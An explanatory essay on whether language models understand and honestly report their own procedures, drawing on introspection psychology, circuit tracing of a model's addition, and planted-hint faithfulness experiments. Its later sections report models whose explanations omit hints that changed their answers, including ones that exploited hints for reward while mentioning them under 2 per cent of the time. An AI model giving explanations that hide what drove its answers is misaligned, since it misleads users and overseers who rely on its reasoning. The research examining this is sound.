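# Whether AI systems understand their own procedures, and when performance can be trusted without an explanation

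## What it would mean for a machine to understand its own procedure

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. They answer questions in medicine, law and mathematics, often correctly, and will also explain how they reached an answer if a user asks. This explanation is a self-report, a term for anything a model writes about its own states, reasons or procedure. A self-report can be wrong even when the answer is right. Computer scientists who study this mismatch have borrowed questions and some experimental designs from psychologists who spent decades studying how much people know about the causes of their own choices. Philosophers also ask when anyone may rely on a system whose workings nobody can follow.

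### From an answer to an explanation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what day of the week 20 July 1969 was, and it correctly answers Sunday. When the user asks how it got the answer, the chatbot replies that 1 January 1969 was a Wednesday, that 20 July came 200 days later, and that 200 days is 28 weeks and four days, which gives Sunday. Every step is correct. But Apollo 11 landed on the Moon that day, and many texts mention that it was a Sunday, so a model trained on them may not need to count the days.

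To produce the answer, the program first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks a token and adds it to the text. Each further token requires another pass through the layers with the longer text, but the answer "Sunday" may take only one pass.

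When the user asks for an explanation, the same model processes a longer text, which now includes the question about the date, the word "Sunday" and the request. It generates the explanation one token at a time, with perhaps a hundred passes for a short paragraph. These passes could draw on the one that produced "Sunday", since activations from earlier positions in the text remain available to later ones. But the date, the weekday and the request are enough to generate the counting argument, because textbooks and web pages contain many such arguments. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees the second computation uses the representation that drove the first. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives a later explanation more text to draw on, but it remains unclear whether the written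 reasoning produced the answer.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether small open models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, that sentence raised the rate at which three models picked the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 per cent. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

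When an explanation does not mention the expert's sentence, the computation that produced it may or may not have used that sentence. Eftekharizadeh tried to find out which by intervening on the activations. In the three main models, each apparent sign that the explanation drew on the sentence failed against a suitable control. In the most promising case, a control fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. One result in the fourth model did pass, but a confound weakens it. The evidence does not establish that the explanations drew on the sentence, but it falls well short of showing that they did not. The three main models are also small, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

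### Five things the phrase can mean

"The model understands its own procedure" can mean at least five things, and the date example pulls them apart.

The least demanding standard for understanding a procedure is that the system can carry it out. A model meets this standard, as a digital watch does, if it gives the correct weekday for enough dates to rule out luck.

A system may also be able to describe a correct procedure for the task, such as the counting argument, which gives the right answer to anyone who follows it from the right starting weekday. But that argument describes calendars and could be printed in an almanac, so the ability to produce it is weak evidence about anything inside the model.

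A self-report is faithful if it correctly describes the procedure the system actually used. If the model retrieved "Sunday" from what it had learned about the Moon landing, the counting argument is a false account of how it got the answer, even though its arithmetic is correct. The reply that the date was familiar would sound weak but be true.

A self-report can be faithful by luck, however. Suppose a model's training texts include many articles on how language models memorise famous facts, and it has learned to write "I retrieved it" whenever someone asks about a well-known date. For 20 July 1969, the report happens to be right. If engineers retrained the model to count days, it might go on writing the same sentence, which would now be wrong. A self-report is grounded if the state or process it describes causes it, so that the report would change if the state or process did. Only then does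 the model give the description because it used that procedure. Even a thousand faithful transcripts cannot establish grounding if the procedure never varies. The investigator has to change the procedure, keep the question the same, and see whether the report changes to match.

In the practical sense, a system understands its procedure when it uses what it knows about that procedure to predict and correct its own errors. A model that retrieves weekdays should do well on 20 July 1969 and worse on 20 July 1847, whose weekday few texts record. A model that could use this fact would warn the user about the 1847 date or work out the weekday by counting. This ability does not simply build on the others. Feedback in training could teach a model to hedge on obscure dates without any account of why it fails there, much as a driver learns to distrust a fuel gauge without knowing how it works. A model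 could also give a fully grounded report of its procedure without using it to predict or correct errors.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and attacked the idea that skilful action always applies a proposition the agent has already considered. His main argument is a regress. If doing something intelligently required first considering a rule for it, then considering that rule, which can itself be done well or badly, would require first considering another rule, and so on without end. Some intelligent action must therefore happen without considering a rule first.

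On Ryle's view, a system that names weekdays well and explains itself badly lacks skill at explaining but is still skilled with dates. He did not think good output was enough for intelligence, however. He refused to call a well-regulated clock intelligent, even though it keeps good time, because he required anything skilled to notice its mistakes and adapt to new cases. That requirement is close to the practical sense of understanding above, and a digital watch does not meet it.

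Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a species of knowing that, a position philosophers call intellectualism. They start from grammar. "I know how to swim" has the same build as "I know where she has been", and knowing where she has been seems to consist in knowing a fact. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, surveys the logic of such expressions and gives Jaakko Hintikka's formula for knowing who *b* is:

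∃x K(b = x)

Knowing who *b* is means that there is somebody of whom one knows that *b* is that person, or ∃xK(b = x). This is stronger than K∃x(b = x), which is only knowing that *b* is somebody or other. The intellectualist account of skill takes the first form: there is a way *w* that one knows to be a way to find the weekday. Stanley and Williamson add that one must know this under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly a form that can guide action. Otherwise a person who had only watched swimmers from the bank would count as knowing how to swim. Wang lists whether knowing how reduces to knowing that among the frequently debated questions of epistemology.

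Under intellectualism, a system that performs well but explains badly may still know how to do the task. Knowledge in a practical form need not be available for speech, so the system may have the knowledge but be unable to access it when explaining. Unlike Ryle's view, intellectualism also gives reason to expect that something in the system represents the way of doing the task, which an investigator could look for in the activations. Neither view establishes which procedure a system used on a given occasion. Even a person who knows two ways of working out the day of the week for a date can be wrong about which one she just used.

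### How well people know their own procedures

People sometimes give wrong accounts of how they do things, and how often this happens matters because most readers will judge a machine's self-knowledge by the human standard. The classic case against human self-knowledge is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which borrows an example from the psychologist George Miller. A man asked for his mother's maiden name remembers it at once, but when asked how he came up with it, he can only answer that it just came to him. People admit that they don't know how they remember things, yet they talk fluently about why they like a person or chose a product. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those fluent answers come from.

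In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent, for which the target answer was "Tide". Eight such pairs together doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the word pairs.

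People also made the opposite error, crediting influences that had no detectable effect. When 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, cutting a passage about a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage believed it had increased the impact, and almost exactly the same proportion of those who had read the shortened version predicted that it would.

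That last detail supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They propose that people answer by consulting a theory about what usually causes what, and that this theory is equally available to a bystander. The report is right if the real cause is prominent and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this account, human reports are sometimes faithful but never grounded.

Because these studies compared groups, they couldn't prove that position had influenced any particular shopper. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect mistaken explanations in individuals. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then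 asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately detected 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including those reported in the interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. A man who had picked a blonde, for example, might say he chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere and plausible account of one's own reasons that is not based on access to them. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so their explanations sometimes still reflected the real choice. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews also ruled out the possibility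 that participants had noticed something odd but were reluctant to say so. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had never led to.

Critics have argued that both findings show less than claimed, especially the stocking study. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) take up an argument first made by Smith and Miller in 1978. Shoppers inspected the stockings from left to right. If they preferred the current pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up choosing the right-most of four identical pairs, and "quality" would correctly describe their rule. On this account, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views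 flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, makes the related argument that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

The same complaint applies to machines. The abundance of articles about the Moon landing is one cause of the answer "Sunday", but the procedure is retrieval, and a self-report can describe retrieval correctly without mentioning the articles. Similarly, a defender of the models in the expert-cue experiment could argue that the cue only influenced how the models weighed the options, so an explanation based on the options' merits is not false. Whether a report is faithful depends partly on whether the question was about the input that made the difference or the steps that followed.

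This objection does not apply to choice blindness, since dark hair cannot have been the reason for picking a blonde. But participants were holding the wrong photograph when asked to explain their choice, and people misled in this way may still remember their reasons well enough in ordinary cases. The experiment also had no independent measure of why people chose the faces they did, so it cannot show that the reasons they give in everyday life are invented.

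Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) built such a measure in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine listed attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For the homes task, 147 decision scientists who had read a description of it had predicted 0.44. Participants were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the whole method correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

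The comparison with bystanders was evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view. Morris and colleagues showed bystanders all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the bystanders still inferred the weights less accurately than the participant had reported them. The task made accurate self-reports easier by laying out every attribute in a table. About half of the participants in the homes studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, though the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. The researchers also grant that participants might have relied on private knowledge of their own tastes rather than on introspection.

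Researchers still disagree about how much unconscious influences affect decisions. Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence for such influences anywhere in the research they review, and Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that they understate the evidence. Still, people have only partial access to how they decide. They can often name the factors they weighed but are much less reliable about how they combined them, and when the real cause is obscure, they tend to give a fluent explanation anyway. A model that occasionally confabulates therefore does not fall below the human standard.

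### Whether a report is true, and whether anyone needs it to be

A user who wants a weekday for a pub quiz can look it up in an almanac, so it does not matter to her whether the model counts as it says it does. It does matter to a historian who wants weekdays for ten thousand dates in old ships' logs. If the model counts, its answers for 1847 should be about as reliable as those for 1969, but not if it retrieves them. A true account of the procedure would be useful to her, but she could manage without one by testing the model on a few hundred dates whose weekdays she already knows.

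Other uses depend on the explanation itself. Eftekharizadeh names debugging, judging whether stated reasons are the real ones, and giving users a justification they can read and trust. All of these fail if the explanation is not connected to the computation behind the answer. When an office refuses a benefit on a model's advice, the applicant may instead want grounds she can contest, which a record of accurate decisions in other people's cases does not provide.

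## How a model adds two numbers, and how it says it did

To check whether a model's explanation matches the computation behind its answer, an investigator needs an account of that computation from another source. Such accounts are rare for large language models, but in March 2025 the AI company Anthropic produced one for the sum 36 + 59 and compared it with the model's own explanation. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, gave the answer without writing out any steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Haiku.

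### Tracing 36 + 59

Engineers can read every activation in a model, but a single artificial neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of a model like Haiku has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token. A penalty during training keeps most of the second network's units inactive at any moment. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The version that Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku has 30 million features.

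To find out what a feature does when the model adds, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A diagonal band means the feature responds to sums near a certain value, and a regular lattice of dots means it responds to particular last digits.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features influenced one another, and finally the answer, on a single prompt. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

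A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of *s* and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so arrows of 3, 2 and −1 give an input of 4. To keep the arithmetic this simple, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on that prompt. They also add "error nodes" for whatever the second network failed to reproduce. The full graph is far too large to read, so an algorithm removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

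In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds another for sums near 92. A second path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path, of intermediate precision, that helps narrow the estimate.

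The features that respond to a pair of inputs act like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them as an intermediate step because a single feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot detect an exact sum. Such a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Suppose it detected sums of exactly 5, with an input above zero for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, so together they add up to the same total as the first two, and at least one of them must also be above zero. The feature would then respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well.

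All this describes the imitation, and Haiku itself might work differently, so the researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of chosen features inside Haiku. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. When they suppressed the table entry for 6 and 9, the answer spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only a rough estimate remained.

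The same table entry was also active outside arithmetic exercises. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and broke off just before the year. Haiku predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer "95" in this exchange contained the same features as before.

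The explanation is partly correct, since Haiku does combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the ones column, because without the carried 1 the tens add up to 8. In Haiku, the tens digit comes from the estimate of size, and suppressing the last-digit path left that estimate mostly intact. The answer of 98 is weaker evidence that Haiku doesn't carry than it looks, because someone who carried the 1 but misread the 6 as a 9 would also get 98.

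One would expect this kind of mismatch from the way such models learn. Training on a text containing "36 + 59 = 95" reinforces any internal method that makes 95 more probable. Training on an explanation of a sum reinforces the words that people write, and people write about carrying. Neither text contains information about Haiku's layers, so nothing in this training pushes the model to describe the method it actually uses. Lindsey and colleagues give essentially this account, though Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that it "may" be the reason. Haiku's explanation resembles those in Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in that a bystander who knew nothing about Haiku would have given the same one.

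One sum is not enough to show that Haiku's self-reports are generally false. This is an unusually favourable case for finding a false report, because people have written a great deal about a method of addition that Haiku does not use. If a model happened to work the way people describe, the same imitation would produce a true report, although not a grounded one. The researchers also did not trace what produced Haiku's words about carrying, since the graph they describe for this exchange runs back from "95".

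The question was also ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" often wants a method that justifies the answer, and carrying the 1 does justify it. Haiku's reply is correct in that sense, and misleads only someone who wanted to know what had happened inside the model.

Haiku did not accurately report how it found the sum, but this does not show that it fails to understand addition. It gets the sum right, can state a correct method, and uses the same mechanism for journal volumes and astronomical tables. Nor does using a different method from the standard one show a lack of understanding, since many adults find 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1.

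### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reverse-engineered addition in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models correctly answered between 77 and 98 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100. To find out how a model represents a number, the researchers first compared GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the activations also had a component that rose roughly linearly with the number.

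A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four circles that share one line, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and write the representation of a number *a* as

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of *a* on one circle. The matrix C, which the researchers fit to the data, maps these nine values to the model's thousands of activations.

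Numbers in this form can be added by adding angles, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 sits at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees more, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The circle of period 100 has 3.6 degrees to the unit and gives the whole answer:

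| | Circle of period 10 | Circle of period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of 36 | 216° | 129.6° |
| Position of 59 | 324° | 212.4° |
| Sum, less full turns | 180° | 342° |
| Number at that position | 5 | 95 |

The other circles help because 95 is only 3.6 degrees from 94 and 96 on the large circle, so a slight error there gives the wrong answer. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, and odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

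Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks. In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this helix into the answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, inserted activations for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. Activations predicted by the nine-value formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. For addition, the formula therefore captures most of what the model uses. In three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, a general-purpose statistical summary of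 the activations worked better than the formula.

They could not find the step that adds the angles. The model holds cosines and sines rather than angles, and the textbook way to combine them is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something of this kind but were unable to isolate it. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

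*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle of months, as one might have guessed from earlier research that found the months arranged in a circle in the model's activations. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, and never a month.

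Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which supports the clock account and adds two circles to it. Disabling just the two neurons of period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected if the small circles correct errors on the large ones.

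Feucht and colleagues also found a candidate for the missing multiplication. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities that it computes from its input. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one quantity that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. Their product is the kind the formula requires. But in ordinary sums, both quantities depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the multiplication step remains unclear in the task that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied.

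The clock and Haiku's two paths may be the same strategy at different levels of detail. Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already found, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), that components with long periods approximate the size of an answer, while those with short periods determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. Haiku's two paths divide the work in a similar way. A tool that looks for separate features could represent one circle of period 10 as a set of features for last digits. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Haiku, and different models may well add in different ways.

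### How far the researchers' accounts can be trusted

Anthropic's account of Haiku needs checking, as does Haiku's account of itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer test model with their largest set of features. On a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones, the modified model's most probable next token matched the original's half the time. The graph for a single prompt reproduces the output exactly, but only because error nodes add back what the features miss.

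Interventions provide better evidence, but they also have gaps. If suppressing the 6 in 36 + 59 makes Haiku add 9 to itself, suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92. It answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. The procedure also holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects inside the model match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final output. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one token to another. How Haiku recognises that a journal reference calls for addition is also unexplained.

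The account of Llama has a similar weakness. To steer the model towards a chosen month, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which suggests that something else in the model also contributes to the answer. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The company also tested Anthropic's method in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It found that the method discovers real structure, but saw hints that the method may divide up a computation differently from other tools.

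None of this supports the claim that Haiku carried the 1. An undiscovered carrying mechanism could exist in the part of the computation that the graph misses, but it would have to work alongside the paths that the interventions confirmed. There is good evidence that Haiku's explanation leaves out the estimate of size, but weaker evidence that nothing resembling a carry happens anywhere.

### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

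Haiku added correctly but described its method wrongly. Models can also describe a method or concept correctly and then fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built. They argue that a few "keystone questions" are enough to test whether a person has grasped a concept, because someone who misunderstands it will usually get one of them wrong. A model might explain correctly that the first and third lines of an ABAB stanza rhyme, then complete such a stanza with a word that does not rhyme, which would be odd in a person. They built benchmarks to look for potemkin understanding in models and concluded that it is "pervasive".

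People also break rules they can state, for example when they slip in long division, so an isolated failure proves little. The argument needs common failures that a person given the same definition would not make. Even then, a model that fails to apply a concept may still have something inside that corresponds to it. Llama often gets questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. Yet when Feucht and colleagues transplanted the activations from such failed questions into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 for the October question) 63 per cent of the time. It had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

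Addition can test whether models follow the rules they can recite. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues checked whether 12 leading models gave the same answer to A + B as to B + A, and whether they could still add when symbols replaced the digits. They report that the models did far worse on these tests than on ordinary sums. The symbol test is less convincing, since a person who adds well would also stumble over an unfamiliar set of digits.

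Models can state the rule for carrying but may not follow it. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to choose each digit before it has written the answer for the columns to its right, which determine the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models look only one column ahead. That is enough for 36 + 59, but not for telling 247 + 352 from 247 + 353. The tens column comes to 9 in both, so only the ones column decides whether the answer begins with 5 or 6. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer lists, where carries are more complicated. Someone who believed a model's statement that it carries the 1 would have no reason to expect that failure, because the schoolbook method uses the same rule for ten numbers as for two.

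## Reasons a model writes before and after its answer

Haiku described its method for 36 + 59 only after it had answered, so the description cannot have helped produce the answer. If Haiku had first written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1", it could have used that text to compute the total. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore do part of the computation. An explanation written afterwards may still describe the computation correctly.

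Reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily affect it, since a model may give the same answer whatever it writes first. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting Claude models' chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them, then checking whether the answers changed. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the text's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

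### Why hard tasks leave more in the text

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence in a single pass. Writing helps it do more, because an intermediate result in the text can go through all the layers again. A model that answers 247 + 353 at once cannot compute far enough ahead to include the carry. If it first writes out the sum column by column from the right, the carry is already in the text when it starts on the total.

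When a model cannot get the answer without writing out the steps, those steps have to appear in the text in some form. When it can get the answer in one pass, the text may contain nothing about how it did so. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, call the first case chain of thought as computation and the second chain of thought as rationalisation, using terms from Emmons and colleagues. Which case applies depends on the model as well as the task, because a larger model can do more in one pass.

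Researchers often treat any chain of thought as an explanation. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique present it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 16 of 42.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with the hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The model's faithfulness score is the share of switched answers for which it does.

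*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the same idea as two yes-or-no quantities, influence and mention:

I = 1 if Y′ ≠ Y, and 0 otherwise

M = 1 if the explanation mentions Δ, and 0 otherwise

Here Δ is the inserted text, and Y and Y′ are the model's decisions without and with it. A faithful explanation mentions Δ if and only if Δ changed the decision, so M should equal I. Over a whole set of questions, the correlation between I and M measures how closely mention follows influence. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 10 of those 20 but also 10 of the 80 that changed nothing. The correlation is

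(10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 600 / 1,600 = 0.375

The acknowledgement rate would be 50 per cent, since it covers only the 20 insertions that mattered. A model that mentioned every insertion would score 100 per cent, but readers could not tell from its mentions which insertions had influenced it.

The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts in several ways, such as arranging the example questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. An essay called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* restates the result as a causal diagram. If the question affected the answer only through the written reasoning,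 two prompts that led to the same reasoning would lead to the same answer. Turpin and colleagues in effect compared cases with similar reasoning and different biases, and the answers still differed, so some of the influence must have bypassed the written reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Developers train these models to write long chains of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not omitting the hint to save space. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit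 hints for reward, the models mentioned those hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, from DeepSeek, Qwen, OpenAI, NVIDIA and five other developers. The models answered 300 questions from MMLU, a broad set of academic exam questions, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

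In Young's study, the models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it was their own earlier answer (35.5 per cent) or the user's opinion (53.9 per cent). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in leaked grading code. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found an even larger difference between types of hint in DeepSeek-R1. On 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

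A keyword search of Young's transcripts found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The gap supports a weaker conclusion equally well, because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, nobody had asked about the hint, and a keyword can appear in text that does not say the hint had any influence.

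These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are classified. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and the 89.9 per cent for its successor came from different classifiers, so the gap may partly reflect that difference. Comparisons among Young's own 12 models are more reliable because he scored them all in the same way.

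### What it means when the hint is missing

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish the two. A model's computation is spread over thousands of activations, so putting it into sentences has to lose something. On questions that take several steps, they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, and in some models more than half passed. They also found that an unmentioned hint can still influence the answer through the written reasoning, and that larger token budgets increased how often models mentioned the hint, to as much as 90 per cent in some settings.

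*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint could influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. Writing out a solution involves many small choices, such as which fact to bring in or which option to examine first, and a hint can slightly bias each one. The result reads as ordinary reasoning, with no gap in the logic where the hint came in. Mentioning the hint would not help the model reach the answer, so there is no particular reason to expect it in the text.

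This is a good defence against the charge that the text is invented, but it is less reassuring to anyone who relies on the text. If a model began to favour a diagnosis because the patient had suggested it, a doctor reading the model's careful argument for that diagnosis would want to know.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replies differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work the model cannot do in one pass. Its researchers therefore tested whether models still fail to mention using a hint when using it takes that kind of work.

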